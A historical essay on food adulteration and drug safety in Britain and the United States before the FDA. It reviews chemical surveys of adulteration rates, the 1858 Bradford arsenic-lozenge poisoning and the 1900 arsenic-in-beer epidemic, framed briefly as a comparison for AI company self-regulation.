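# Food Adulteration and Unsafe Medicines Before the FDA, and Whether Companies Can Be Left to Regulate Their Own Safety

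## How food and medicines were sold and regulated before 1938

Until 1906 the United States had no general federal law on food and drugs, and until 1938 a company could sell a new medicine there without showing that it was safe. Makers and shopkeepers cheated a good deal by watering milk, cutting lard with cottonseed oil and selling narcotic "tonics" whose labels did not mention the narcotic. This is not seriously disputed, but it is less clear how often firms that were free to cheat also injured people, and whether they would have stopped without being forced to. People now ask similar questions about the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and the food and drug trades offer a long record for comparison.

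### Why buyers could no longer judge what they bought

Sellers have cheated on food since ancient times. Hutt (2005), in *Food Law & Policy*, cites Greek and Roman writers who described common tricks, and Pliny the Elder thought that smell, colour, weight, taste and fire were enough to expose them. The buyer's position got worse in the nineteenth century. The economist Marc Law attributes this partly to city life, because households bought more of their food from strangers and knew less about how it was made. Factories also introduced unfamiliar products, such as margarine, glucose, canned food and beef shipped in refrigerated rail cars. The home economist Ellen Richards wrote in 1885, "We buy everything, and have no idea of the processes" (quoted in Law and Libecap, 2006, *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*).

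*Sophistication detected* (Atkins, 1991), a history of the British milk trade, suggests that town dwellers put up with bad food mostly because they had little choice and little room to complain, rather than out of ignorance. Customers of slum shops bought a farthing's worth at a time, and many owed the shopkeeper money. Shopkeepers also adulterated goods more for regular customers than for strangers, who might be inspectors. This weakens the argument that traders stay honest to keep their regular customers.

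Chemistry made food easier to adulterate, but it also gave investigators tests for adulteration. Makers could hide decay with preservatives and pass off glucose as part of an expensive maple syrup. The chemist Friedrich Accum published methods for detecting adulterated food in 1820, and the physician Arthur Hassall examined London's groceries under a microscope in the 1850s. How far investigators caught up with the makers is uncertain. Hutt cites the American government chemist C. A. Browne, who complained in 1909 that officials could detect adulteration little better than Pliny could. But Atkins reports that bread, beer and tea in Britain were almost free of adulteration by the end of the 1880s, so the tests must have been good enough to detect the simpler frauds.

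A limit that matters more for safety is that chemists could often tell what was in a food but not what it would do to the person who ate it. Hutt dates the first colonies of laboratory animals for safety testing to the decade after 1911. Before that, the only way to find out whether an ingredient was harmful was to feed it to people and watch for ill effects.

### Fraud, contamination and untested products

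Adulteration means making a product cheaper or better-looking by adding, removing or substituting something without telling the buyer. Misbranding means putting a false or misleading label on it. Safety harm is illness, injury or death that a product causes. Adulteration and misbranding can go on for years without causing safety harm, and safety harm can occur even when the seller is scrupulous.

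Lawmakers did not always keep these apart. In U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) there are six grounds for calling a food adulterated, and the first four are about value for money:

- mixing in something that lowers the food's quality or strength;
- substituting another substance for it;
- taking out a valuable part;
- colouring or coating it to hide damage or inferiority.

Added poisons that may injure health, and filthy, decomposed or diseased animal and vegetable matter, come only later in the definition. So "adulterated" food in a court record from after 1906 could be a watered-down syrup or a dangerous one.

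The UK Parliament's *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* had made this distinction more clearly. Mixing food with something injurious to health carried a fine of up to £50, and six months' hard labour for a repeat offence. Selling an article that was not of the "nature, substance, and quality" the buyer had asked for carried a fine of up to £20. Oddly, the more serious charge was easier to escape by pleading ignorance. A seller could avoid conviction for injurious food by showing that he did not know of the mixture and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. On the lesser charge he needed more than ignorance, such as a written warranty from his supplier.

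When a product did hurt someone, the cause was usually one of these three:

- Quality fraud is selling a product as better or purer than it is, whether or not anyone is hurt. American troops in Mexico in the 1840s suffered from spurious malaria medicine, according to the FDA historian Janssen (1981), in *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels*.
- Contamination is the entry of a dangerous substance or germ that nobody intended. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after receiving diphtheria antitoxin that carried tetanus spores.
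- An untested product is one made as designed, whose danger was unknown because nobody had checked. More than 100 people died in 1937 from a liquid sulfa drug that the Tennessee firm Massengill had made with a toxic solvent.

The causes can overlap. A dairyman who tops up his milk from a foul pump is both defrauding his customers and contaminating the milk. But the two problems call for different remedies. Fines can deter cheating, but they would not have kept the antitoxin in St. Louis from being contaminated or made Massengill test its solvent on an animal first. For example, under the 1906 definition, a drug was adulterated if it fell short of the official standard for its name without disclosing this on the label, or if it fell below the strength and purity its maker claimed. A medicine that matched its maker's own formula was therefore not adulterated, however poisonous the formula was.

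Coppin and High (1999) argued roughly that there was nothing to regulate because adulterated food had caused no health crisis. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, replies that a market can fail without a health crisis if buyers cannot tell what they are paying for. This seems right, but it also means that even good evidence of widespread fraud does not show how many people were hurt.

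### The laws, and what "before the FDA" means

The main dates are these.

- 1848, United States: under U.S. Congress' *Act to prevent the Importation of adulterated and spurious Drugs and Medicines*, customs officers had to examine imported medicines for quality, purity and fitness for medical use. Support dwindled and the programme faded away.
- 1860, Britain: Parliament set a penalty of up to £5 for knowingly selling injurious food, or for selling adulterated food as pure. Local authorities could appoint analysts but did not have to, and in twelve years the whole of the United Kingdom appointed seven.
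- 1872, Britain: Parliament raised the penalties and provided for official sampling. Prosecutors still had to prove that the seller meant to cheat.
- 1875, Britain: Parliament dropped the need to prove intent for the ordinary quality offence and made local authorities appoint an analyst or share a neighbour's.
- 1880 to 1900, United States: nearly every state passed a pure food law.
- 1902, United States: with U.S. Congress' *Act To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins, and analogous products* (1902), the federal government began to license the makers of vaccines and antitoxins.
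- 1906, United States: Congress banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade, after a long fight among rival producers and reformers.
- 1938, United States: Congress required makers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

"Before the FDA" can therefore mean before 1906 or before 1938. The Bureau of Chemistry, a branch of the Department of Agriculture, enforced the 1906 law from the start. Its regulatory arm became the Food and Drug Administration in 1930 or 1931 (accounts differ), and the agency gained the power to keep a new drug off the market only in 1938. When Massengill's medicine killed people, a federal drug law and a federal drug agency already existed, but no rule required anyone to test a medicine before it was sold.

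The markets for food and medicines were never wholly unregulated. Massachusetts required official inspection of beef, pork and fish in 1641, and passed an Act against selling unwholesome provisions in 1785. English judges heard cases about bad food before there was a modern statute on it. *Defining "Food" and "Drug" Mid-to-Late 19th Century* (2022) describes an early one against a baker over the bread he supplied to a military asylum in Chelsea. By 1884 Massachusetts had a general ban on making or selling adulterated food or drugs, which appears in the State Board of Health, Lunacy, and Charity's *Statutes of Massachusetts Relative to the Adulteration of Food and Drugs*. A compilation by the USDA Bureau of Chemistry (1902) lists separate Illinois rules for candy, canned goods, dairy products, ice, veal and vinegar, and an Indiana law on sanitation in places that produced food.

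Much of this law was not enforced. Law and Libecap found that only about half of the state pure food laws named an agency to enforce them. They found no systematic pattern of manufacturers buying off regulators; enforcement was weak because state governments were small and short of money. An out-of-state manufacturer could also avoid a state's food law by shipping goods in an "original and unbroken package", and lawsuits were little help against a distant firm. Enforcement was weak in Britain too until local bodies began to spend money on it. After the 1872 Act, the London parish of Clerkenwell resolved to hire an analyst at £100 a year and made one of its sanitary inspectors the adulteration inspector, according to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell*.

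### Between voluntary conduct and premarket approval

Lawmakers had options besides doing nothing or approving every product in advance. Hutt ranks legal controls from simple policing of the marketplace at the bottom to premarket approval at the top. Compliance with standards, premarket testing and premarket notification fall in between. Other arrangements need little or no help from the state, and most of them had appeared somewhere in the food and drug trades by 1938.

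Voluntary conduct means safety measures that a firm takes when no law requires them. Janssen, who spent much of his career at the FDA, grants that many firms were making reliable and wholesome products before 1906, and companies such as Heinz and the National Biscuit Company built brands on that reputation. In Britain, after the medical journal *The Lancet* printed Hassall's results with the names and addresses of traders, a few of the more astute ones began to advertise purity. Atkins judges that most wholesalers and retailers carried on as before until prosecution became likely. Customers could also discourage a willing firm. The managing director of the Aylesbury Dairy Company said in 1901 that he had been trying for years to stop colouring the milk, and that customers complained when he did.

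Under self-regulation, an industry writes safety rules and applies them to its own members, as the food guilds of medieval London did alongside Parliament, the city and the courts. Experts from outside the trade can also write the rules. According to a chronology from North Dakota State University, the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists set up a committee on food standards in 1898, and states began copying its standards into their statutes.

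A third-party audit is an inspection by an outside body, often one that the inspected firm chooses and pays. The closest early example is probably the scheme the American Medical Association launched in 1905. FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* describes it as a private, voluntary means of controlling a substantial part of the drug market, and it lasted more than half a century. A firm can also pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector. From 1897 American tea importers paid for the inspection of their tea, but customs officers carried it out. Britain's 1875 Act barred anyone with an interest in the local food or drug trade from serving as that area's analyst.

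Disclosure rules allow a product to be sold but require the seller to describe it. The 1906 law required medicine labels to list the amounts of alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin and several other drugs in the product, but makers of wholesome proprietary foods could generally keep their formulas secret. Disclosure helps buyers who read the label, understand it and have an alternative.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It depends on the victim knowing what caused the injury and who made the product, which is one reason medieval London required bakers to put their names on their loaves. Policing the marketplace also happens after the sale, but officials look for the problem instead of victims. Under the 1906 law, the Bureau of Chemistry examined samples, the seller got a hearing, and prosecutors could then go to court or have the goods seized. The fine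 for a first interstate offence was at most $200.

Licensing lets the government control who may make or sell a product, though the extent of that control depends on the grounds for refusing or withdrawing permission. London's milk retailers had to register from 1885, but the authorities could not remove anyone from the register until 1908. The federal licences of 1902 for vaccines and antitoxins had a different weakness. *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2017) shows that the Public Health Service could not refuse a licence to a product merely because it did not work. Its officials therefore interpreted the Act narrowly, so that fewer worthless drugs would carry a government licence.

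Premarket approval is the strictest form of regulation, since nobody may sell the product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it. In 1938, Congress applied it to the safety of new drugs and little else. Makers did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. The 1938 law prohibited poisonous substances in food, but a manufacturer could add a new chemical to food without first showing that it was safe. Congress did not require that proof for food additives until 1958.

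## Chemical surveys: how much food was adulterated and how much was dangerous

Chemists in Britain and the United States tested hundreds of thousands of food samples in the second half of the nineteenth century. The share they called adulterated ranged from under 8 per cent to over 60 per cent, probably mostly because they bought different foods from different sellers. Few counted the dangerous samples separately, so it is easier to estimate how often sellers cheated than how often the cheating put anyone at risk, though neither estimate is very precise.

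### Hassall's London samples

Hassall bought his samples for *The Lancet* from London dealers between 1851 and 1854, and collected the results in *Food Adulterations* (1855). These are some of them:

| Food | Samples | What Hassall found |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard | 42 | wheat flour and turmeric in all 42 |
| Bread (two series) | 49 | alum in all 49 |
| Ground coffee (first series) | 34 | chicory in 31 |
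| Cayenne pepper | 28 | 24 adulterated, 13 of them with red lead |
| Curry powder | 26 | 19 adulterated, 8 of them with red lead |
| Bottled fruit and vegetables | 33 | copper in 27 |
| Milk | 26 | 11 watered, by 10 to 50 per cent |
| Lard | over 100 | 7 adulterated |
| Ground allspice | 21 | 1 adulterated |
| Mace | 12 | all genuine |

An average across these foods would mean little because adulteration varied so much between them. Londoners could hardly get pure mustard at any price, while every sample of mace was pure. Hassall found only one adulterated sample of allspice, and his explanation was that the spice was so cheap that there was little to gain by adulterating it.

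Most of the adulteration Hassall found was bulking with flour, chicory, starch or water. He thought colouring was the worst kind, because makers used compounds of lead, copper, mercury and arsenic. Coloured sweets were the extreme case. In more than a hundred samples, he found yellow lead chromate 59 times, red lead 12 times, copper arsenite nine times and the mercury pigment vermilion six times. Some parcels contained three or four poisons.

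Hassall was careful about rumours, which makes the rest of his work more believable. He complained that earlier writers had copied stories from one another, so he listed the adulterants he had found himself separately from those he knew only from books. He found water in the milk but none of the rumoured chalk or sheep's brains. He tested a dozen Manila cheroots for opium and found none.

One of Hassall's repeat tests suggests how quickly the adulteration rate could change. He bought coffee at 34 shops and got three genuine samples, then returned to the same shops a few days later and got nine, an improvement he credited to his own earlier report. The numbers are small, and 25 shops still sold him chicory mixtures as coffee, but a rate measured during a public scandal may not hold a month later.

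### What Smart's two groups of shops show

In 1881 the US National Board of Health published a report by Charles Smart, an army doctor who had tested 713 samples of tea, coffee, sugar, flour, spices, sweets and other groceries. According to *Adulterations of Food* (1881), a short notice of the report, fewer than 8 per cent of the 304 samples from the most reputable dealers showed any important adulteration. Of the other 409, which came from sources that looked suspicious, 44 per cent were adulterated.

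Pooling the groups gives at most 24 bad samples from reputable dealers and about 180 from suspect ones, or 204 out of 713 (about 29 per cent). That rate depends on where Smart shopped, and he got 57 per cent of his samples from suspect sources. If households bought a fifth of their groceries from those sources, the rate would be about 15 per cent for the same shops and goods. In a poor district where households bought four-fifths of their groceries there, it would be about 37 per cent.

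Poor districts may really have looked like that. Hassall thought richer customers usually got genuine goods by paying high prices at the best shops, while most people bought wherever food was cheapest. But New York officials found that the worst medicines were often the most expensive.

Smart judged most of the adulteration harmless. His exceptions were alum in bread and baking powder, calcium sulphate in place of cream of tartar, poisonous pigments in sweets, and diluted milk, although milk is not in the list of foods he tested. The notice gives no count of these exceptions, so Smart's 29 per cent cannot be split into harmful and harmless parts. It presents the results as good news and finds no strong case for special legislation.

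That same month a committee of the House of Representatives concluded the opposite, that adulteration seriously endangered public health. Its report, *Adulteration of Food* (1881), relied heavily on a paper by George Angell, a Boston campaigner who had collected letters from chemists, doctors and merchants. Angell too cited Smart, who had remarked that adulteration was at least as common in America as it had been in England when the campaign against it began there. Both sides could cite Smart because he had found a good deal of fraud but not much poison.

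Angell's own evidence is harder to use. George Mariner, a Chicago chemist, told him that 12 of 14 brands of sugar contained tin chloride, which Mariner called an active poison. Ellen Richards, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 60 white sugars from Massachusetts and found no tin in any of them. Angell suggested that New England sugar might be better, perhaps because of two years of agitation there. One of the chemists may also have been wrong about the tin, and exchanging samples would have settled the question. R. U. Piper, a Chicago physician who also wrote to Angell, thought that no more than 10 per cent of the milk dealers sold in the city was wholesome and unadulterated. Letters like these deserve less weight than Smart's counts because the writers mostly gave general impressions and did not explain how they got their samples.

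### State and city inspectors

Officials did much of the later testing and found high rates of adulteration. Massachusetts inspectors found it in over 60 per cent of samples in 1881 and 36.9 per cent in 1886, according to Wedderburn's *Special Report on the Extent and Character of Food Adulterations* (1892). *Food Adulteration and Its Detection* (1887), by the government chemist Jesse Battershall, lists New York State's 1882 results for nine foods, which total 204 bad samples out of 560, or 36 per cent. Kentucky's agricultural experiment station found 290 of 727 samples adulterated in 1898 and 1899.

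New Jersey's figures for 1889 look the worst. Putnam summarised them in *Sanitation* (1890) from the report of the state's Dairy Commissioner. Inspectors failed 306 of 649 ground spices, 83 of 111 honeys, 38 of 64 molasses samples and 159 of 192 jams and jellies. Only 10 of 50 ground coffees were pure. One "currant jelly" contained starch, water, acetic acid, glucose, colouring and an artificial currant flavour. Of 107 imported canned foods, 88 failed, chiefly because canners had added copper to make the vegetables greener. All 13 American cans were sound. Seven of ten pickle samples also contained copper, which brings the total to 721 failures in 1,196 samples, or 60 per cent.

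These inspectors were looking for offenders. Each sample cost Massachusetts an average of $1.79 to collect and analyse, so they had little reason to buy food they expected to be pure. The failure rates are therefore probably well above the rate for everything on sale in the state, though nobody can say by how much.

The same problem affects claims that adulteration fell. G. W. Wigner, an English prize essayist, put adulteration in Britain at about 65 per cent in 1860 and 16 per cent in 1878. Official returns began only in the later 1870s, so the 1860 figure must come from private samples like Hassall's, which were weighted towards coffee, spices and other goods notorious for adulteration. Some of the fall Wigner reported therefore reflects a change in what people tested.

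The British returns after 1875 are more comparable with one another. Battershall gives adulteration rates of 18.1 per cent for 1875–76 and 16.4 per cent for 1883. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Fulham* gives rates for England and Wales of 11.2 per cent in 1890 and 10.3 per cent in 1894, by which time analysts were testing 39,516 samples a year. London's rate in 1894 was higher, at 14.2 per cent. Some of the national decline could come from analysts testing more ordinary goods as their numbers grew. But a real improvement seems likely, because the decline fits Atkins's finding that bread, beer and tea were almost clean by the end of the 1880s.

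### Where "15 per cent adulterated, 2 per cent deleterious" comes from

According to one much-repeated summary, 15 per cent of American food in this period was adulterated but only 2 per cent was harmful. William Gilman Thompson's textbook *Practical Dietetics With Special Reference To Diet In Disease* attributes both numbers to a report by Alexander Wedderburn, a special agent of the US Department of Agriculture.

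Wedderburn's 1892 report supports only the 15 per cent figure. He thought it safe to estimate that at least 15 per cent of the country's food was adulterated in some way. The 2 per cent figure he discusses next to it is a trade paper's estimate, from the *American Grocer*, of all adulteration, including the harmless kinds. Wedderburn rejected it for the country as a whole. He allowed that it might hold in New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, where officials enforced good laws tolerably well, but largely withdrew this in a footnote. Unless he gave a separate figure for harmful food elsewhere, Thompson or somebody before him seems to have presented a trade paper's low estimate of all adulteration as a government estimate of harmful adulteration.

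The 15 per cent did not come from a survey either. Wedderburn was repeating it from his earlier *A Popular Treatise on the Extent and Character of Food Adulterations* (1890), the department's Bulletin 25. According to its covering letter, the bulletin was meant to collate well-authenticated facts in popular form for the people and Congress, in contrast to Bulletin 13, the department's technical series on particular foods. Wedderburn compiled Bulletin 25 from federal and state studies, laws and inspection reports, with some data from New Jersey.

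For the 1892 report, Wedderburn wrote to officials and merchants and received replies from 25 states. Some correspondents knew very little. Alabama's state chemist had no results worth reporting, and San Francisco's health department had milk analysed "once in a while" but tested nothing else. Wedderburn admitted that critics had attacked the 15 per cent estimate and that only government inspection could establish the true figure for food. He also used the estimate to put the annual loss at nearly $700 million. That sum seems to count the full price of every adulterated item as lost, although a customer whose milk is one-tenth water loses only about a tenth of the price.

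If both percentages were right anyway, two in every fifteen adulterated items, or about one in seven or eight, would have been harmful, so most adulteration would indeed have been harmless. But if 2 per cent of all food was harmful, a household that bought 50 items a week would have brought home about one harmful item every week. That is much less comforting than Thompson made it sound, unless "deleterious" includes things that do harm only in large amounts or over many years.

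Wedderburn does support the qualitative judgement that adulteration was widespread and generally "fraudulent rather than dangerous". Smart and Battershall thought the same, and so did the chemist Edgar Richards, in *Some Food Substitutes and Adulterants* (1890). Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than four separate investigations would provide, because Battershall, Richards and Wedderburn all drew on reports from the state boards of health, and Richards cites Battershall.

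### From samples to what people ate

Even a fair sample of shops would not show how much of the national diet was adulterated, because chemists counted a jar of pepper and a sack of flour as one sample each. In New York's 1882 results, 112 of 180 spice samples were adulterated (62 per cent), compared with 8 of 117 flour samples (7 per cent). The combined rate is 40 per cent. But if a household bought 95 pounds of flour for every 5 pounds of spice, under 10 per cent of that food by weight would have come from adulterated lots. The pattern was the same in Kentucky, where 45 of 57 catsup and pickle samples failed and all 20 wheat flour samples passed.

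Bread is a counterexample, since people ate it every day and Hassall found alum in every loaf he tested. Milk is another, because infants who were not breastfed often had nothing else.

Chemists also missed some adulteration. Hassall noted that pure tobacco varied so much in composition that a maker could add a good deal of sugar, salts or water and no analyst could prove it. Wedderburn pointed out that patent medicines and yeast powders had no agreed formula, so nobody could define a pure one. These gaps make the reported rate too low, while targeted sampling makes it too high. There is no good way to work out the net effect, but for ordinary groceries in a reputable American shop around 1880, Smart's figure of under 8 per cent is probably the best single estimate.

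### How many adulterated samples were dangerous

The Paris Municipal Laboratory did what most American and British analysts did not, and sorted its bad samples into injurious and not injurious. Battershall reprinted the results:

| Year | Samples tested | Good or passable | Bad, not injurious | Bad, injurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 6,258 | 3,088 | 2,608 | 562 |
| 1882 | 10,752 | 5,386 | 3,822 | 1,544 |

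At the Paris laboratory, 9 per cent of all samples were injurious in 1881 and 14 per cent in 1882, or 18 and 29 per cent of the bad samples. The laboratory failed about half of what it tested, so it was probably testing a lot of food that was already under suspicion, and the share of all samples would not hold for Paris as a whole. The share of bad samples may be a little more reliable, but it rose by more than half in one year. A change in the samples or in the laboratory's standards is a more likely explanation than Parisian fraud becoming so much more dangerous in twelve months.

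In New Jersey, if all 88 failed cans and all seven coppered pickles were dangerous, they made up 95 of the 721 failures, or 13 per cent. The true number could be higher, because some of the molasses contained tin and the jams contained aniline dyes of unknown effect. It could also be much lower, because not every failed can contained copper, and a little copper in a can of peas may have been harmless.

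All these counts depend on what the chemist believed to be harmful, and the toxicology was crude. Hassall listed Prussian blue, which Chinese makers used to colour green tea, as injurious, but doctors now give a purified form by mouth to treat thallium poisoning. A New York court accepted that certain Ping Suey teas contained gypsum, Prussian blue and sand, but refused to stop their sale without proof of a serious danger to public health. The dispute over preservatives such as borax and salicylic acid was also about whether they were harmful.

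Edgar Richards argued that manufacturers were happy to cheat their customers but did not want to poison them, because the customers would stop buying. If a dangerous colouring got into food through carelessness or ignorance, he thought the symptoms would soon reveal it. His example was bakers in Philadelphia who had killed several people about a year before by colouring cakes with lead chromate.

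This works for a dose large enough to make people ill at once, but not for slow poisons, as Hassall had explained 35 years earlier. He warned that small daily amounts of lead, copper, mercury and arsenic could build up in the body, which is true of lead and mercury at least, and he described cases of lead poisoning from adulterated snuff. Someone who had eaten red lead in curry powder for years and developed stomach pains would have had no particular reason to blame the curry. O. W. Wight, Milwaukee's health commissioner, was sure that adulteration killed people but thought it useless to try to estimate how many.

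### Milk, medicines and germs

The share of adulteration counted as harmful depends heavily on how harm is defined, as watered milk shows. Edgar Richards pointed out that an infant or invalid living on diluted milk could starve, and Canada's Adulteration Act treated added water in milk as injurious to health. A chemist looking for poisons would class the same milk only as fraud, because water is not a poison. Milk made up 51 per cent of the adulterations that British analysts classified between 1875 and 1880. Most of the watered samples among these would have counted as dangerous under the Canadian rule, but almost none would have if only poisons counted.

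Medicines raise a similar problem. Wedderburn thought weakened drugs did more harm than most adulterated food, because a doctor could no longer tell what dose he was giving. Pennsylvania pharmacists had reported on 50 samples of laudanum, an opium tincture. Its morphine strength should have been between 1.2 and 1.6, but all the samples fell short, ranging from almost nothing to 1.19. A patient given weak laudanum stays in pain. The greater danger comes when someone used to weak laudanum takes the usual amount from a bottle of nearly full strength. Wedderburn wrote that such a dose would bring "permanent and final relief", meaning death. Hassall had made the same complaint about London drugs in 1855 and was sure the problem killed many people each year, but he had no count.

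The biggest gap in the surveys is germs. Chemists looked for added substances, so undiluted milk could pass every test for adulteration while carrying typhoid. The Victorian Web, an online history resource, describes ice cream in which a London medical officer found bacteria, lice, fleas and bedbugs, and links such ice cream to diphtheria, scarlet fever and diarrhoea. It also quotes an 1862 Privy Council estimate that a fifth of the butcher's meat in England and Wales came from animals that were considerably diseased or had died of disease. A seller of dirty ice cream may not have been cheating anyone. Selling diseased meat as sound was quality fraud, but a test for flour or red lead would have missed it.

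The judgement that adulteration was "seldom dangerous" is reasonable for the additives that chemists could identify, with the clear exceptions of coloured sweets and spices containing red lead. But it shows little about how safe the food was.

### Why modern fraud databases do not give a rate

Compilers of modern food-fraud databases collect cases that regulators, courts, journalists and scientists have reported over several decades. They can calculate what share of these cases involved a hazardous adulterant, but not what share of products on sale contained one, because the databases don't include unadulterated products. The Victorian surveys are more useful in this respect, because the analysts knew how many samples they had tested, including the ones that passed.

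The share of dangerous cases is also biased upward, because a fraud that puts people in hospital is much more likely to be noticed. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds in a year and 50 of them are dangerous. If the database records half of the dangerous ones but only one in twenty of the others, it will hold about 25 dangerous cases and 48 harmless ones. About a third of the recorded frauds would then be dangerous, compared with one in twenty of all frauds. Better laboratories and more reporting would also add records in later years even if fraud stayed constant. Such databases can help inspectors decide which foods and adulterants to test for, but their hazardous share is not comparable with Smart's 8 per cent or the Paris figures.

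## Food poisonings traced to adulteration or contamination

The best evidence of how customers came to be hurt is the record of particular poisonings, since surveys of shops could show only how often sellers cheated. Three poisonings are unusually well documented: arsenic in sweets in Bradford in 1858, arsenic in English beer in 1900, and melamine in Chinese infant milk in 2008. In all three, somebody was saving money on an ingredient, but only in China did anyone deliberately add the harmful substance.

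### Arsenic in Bradford sweets, 1858

Joseph Neal made peppermint lozenges in Bradford, in the north of England. Sugar cost 6½d a pound and filler cost ½d, so he replaced some of the sugar with powdered gypsum, known locally as "daft". This was an ordinary fraud over quality, since gypsum is indigestible but not poisonous. Neal later said that other people used a ton for every pound he used.

In October 1858 he ran out of daft and sent his lodger to buy more from Charles Hodgson, a druggist in nearby Shipley. Hodgson was ill in bed, and his assistant, William Goddard, had worked there only a few weeks. Goddard knew that the daft was in a cask in the attic, but there were two identical casks. The one he opened held arsenic trioxide and was labelled only on the base. He sold the lodger twelve pounds of it. Lindley's *Arsenic, but No Old Lace* describes arsenic as cheap, odourless, tasteless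 and easy to confuse with flour or sugar.

Several people then had a chance to notice that something was wrong with the lozenges. The workman who mixed them found the paste unusually smooth and began to vomit. Neal tasted the sweets and vomited too, but neither man blamed the lozenges. William Hardaker, who sold them from a market stall, noticed that they were darker than usual and bargained a halfpenny a pound off the price. He ate some, went home ill and left his assistant to keep selling. By closing time on Saturday the stall had sold about a thousand. A chemist later found 11 to 16 grains of arsenic in each lozenge, and four and a half grains could kill a man.

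About 20 people died and more than 200 fell ill. The first deaths looked like cholera, but on the Sunday a police constable linked them to the sweets. The police seized nearly 36 of the 40 pounds Hardaker had bought, sent bellmen round the town and posted printed warnings overnight.

Magistrates sent Neal, Hodgson and Goddard for trial for manslaughter. The judge dismissed the case against Neal because he had not been present when his lodger bought the powder or when his workman made the sweets. He dismissed the case against Goddard because Goddard had been following his master's instructions. Later that month he stopped Hodgson's trial and told the jury to acquit. Each decision may have been fair to the man concerned, but together they left nobody legally responsible for the deaths.

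The immediate cause was contamination, since nobody meant to put arsenic in the sweets. But the fraud made the accident possible, because a confectioner who used only sugar would have had no reason to buy white powder from a shop that also stocked poison. In *An Account of the Epidemic Outbreak of Arsenical Poisoning Occurring in Beer-Drinkers*, Reynolds reports the same mistake at Hyères in France in 1888, when someone put white arsenic instead of gypsum into wine. Nearly 500 people were affected.

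Parliament had tried to prevent such accidents in 1851, when it required sellers to record sales of arsenic and to colour most of it with soot or indigo. Record-keeping could not help when the seller thought he was selling gypsum. The Bradford poisoning then helped bring about the 1860 Act, but Neal could have escaped its penalty for injurious food because he did not know about the arsenic. The £5 penalty for selling adulterated food as pure was probably too small to stop him using gypsum.

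### Arsenic in English beer, 1900

Brewers could make cheap beer by using glucose and invert sugar alongside malt. This was legal, and an official inquiry had concluded in 1899 that such ingredients were not harmful. Manufacturers made the sugars by treating starch or cane sugar with sulphuric acid.

Bostock & Co., a sugar maker near Liverpool, had bought its acid since 1888 from Nicholson & Sons of Leeds. The acid was mostly free of arsenic until March 1900, when Nicholson began sending an unpurified kind made from pyrites, an ore that often contains arsenic. Nicholson said afterwards that it had not known what Bostock used the acid for, and that it could have supplied a clean grade if asked. Evidently neither Bostock nor the roughly 200 breweries that bought its sugar checked what they were getting.

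The arsenic became more dilute at each step. Reynolds, a Manchester physician, reported that it made up 1.4 per cent of the acid, 0.08 per cent of the glucose and 0.025 per cent of the invert sugar. The beer contained two to just over four parts per million. His patients drank about two to 16 pints a day, which works out at roughly 2 to 36 milligrams of arsenic. A single Bradford lozenge contained at least 700 milligrams. The beer therefore poisoned people over weeks or months, and they didn't all fall ill at once.

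#### How doctors found the cause

The patients had numb and painful hands and feet, and some became paralysed. Manchester doctors knew these symptoms well as "alcoholic neuritis", a nerve disease they blamed on drink, and many of the patients drank heavily. When cases multiplied in the summer of 1900, some doctors suggested that people were drinking more because of war fever, or were spending money from war charities on beer. In the Yorkshire town of Ilkley, some of Bampton's patients worked at the local brewery, but Bampton admitted in *Arsenic in Beer* (1901) to having blamed influenza at first. Other doctors there suspected the after-effects of mild diphtheria.

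Reynolds had doubted for years that alcohol itself caused the neuritis, because in Manchester he saw it only in beer drinkers and never in people who drank only spirits. He also noticed that many of the new patients had rashes, and that a few had shingles. Arsenic was the only drug he knew of that could cause shingles. He formed the hypothesis on 15 November, got the beer his patients drank on the 17th, and found arsenic in it on the 18th. Four days later another investigator, Sheridan Delépine, traced the arsenic to the sugar.

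Reynolds's test was simple, and anyone could have done it in June. *The Beer Bill* (1901), an article in the medical journal *The Hospital*, complained that nobody had opened an official inquiry during nearly six months of rising sickness. A government order of 1879 required doctors who treated the poor to send regular lists of new cases of sickness to the local health officer, but the order had fallen out of use.

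Brewers responded quickly once their beer came under suspicion. In late November they were still denying that beer contained arsenic but were already withdrawing suspect supplies, the South Canterbury Times' *British and Foreign* (1900) reported. By mid-December their association had pledged to recall or destroy all the affected beer, according to Hansard (1900). One large Manchester brewery sent telegrams to every pub it had supplied. Others were slower, and courts fined some whose beer was still on sale. So most of the damage happened before the brewers knew about the arsenic, and better intentions would have helped only if they had led somebody to test the sugar.

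#### How many people the beer killed

Historians often give a figure of at least 70 deaths, as *The Pure Beer Campaign and Arsenic Poisoning, 1896–1903* (1998) does. The government appointed a Royal Commission under the physicist Lord Kelvin. According to *The Arsenical Commission* (1903), its final report put the known cases at 6,000 and the ascertained deaths at over 100. Reynolds thought it impossible to give a number because doctors had treated many victims for rheumatism, gastritis or alcoholism. Alice Booker, a Salford widow, complained of pain and weakness for six months before she died in November 1900. Weaste Heritage Trail's *The Salford "Poisoned Beer" Scandal* records that her death certificate gave the cause as peripheral neuritis.

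The death registers Reynolds quotes suggest that even 100 is too low. In the first ten months of 1900, 253 people in Manchester died of neuritis, alcoholism or cirrhosis, compared with an average of 167 in the same months of the previous three years. In Salford, 66 people died of neuritis or alcoholism between the end of July and the end of November, compared with about 13 expected from the rate earlier in the year. That makes roughly 140 extra deaths in two neighbouring towns. Alcohol alone may have caused some of these deaths. But the Manchester count stops before November, and neither count includes victims whose doctors certified heart disease, which Reynolds thought was the main way the arsenic killed.

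#### What the Royal Commission found

The Commission confirmed that contaminated sugar had caused most of the cases. It also found similar illness in places where brewers had not used that sugar, and traced it to malt dried over gas coke containing arsenic. In some districts, beer had contained appreciable amounts of arsenic for many years. *The Place of Arsenic in the Production of Disease* (1902) concluded that much of Manchester's long-standing "alcoholic neuritis" had really been arsenic poisoning. *Alcoholic and Arsenical Neuritis* (1903) reports Reynolds's stronger view that true alcoholic neuritis was rare and that the more common kind came from arsenic.

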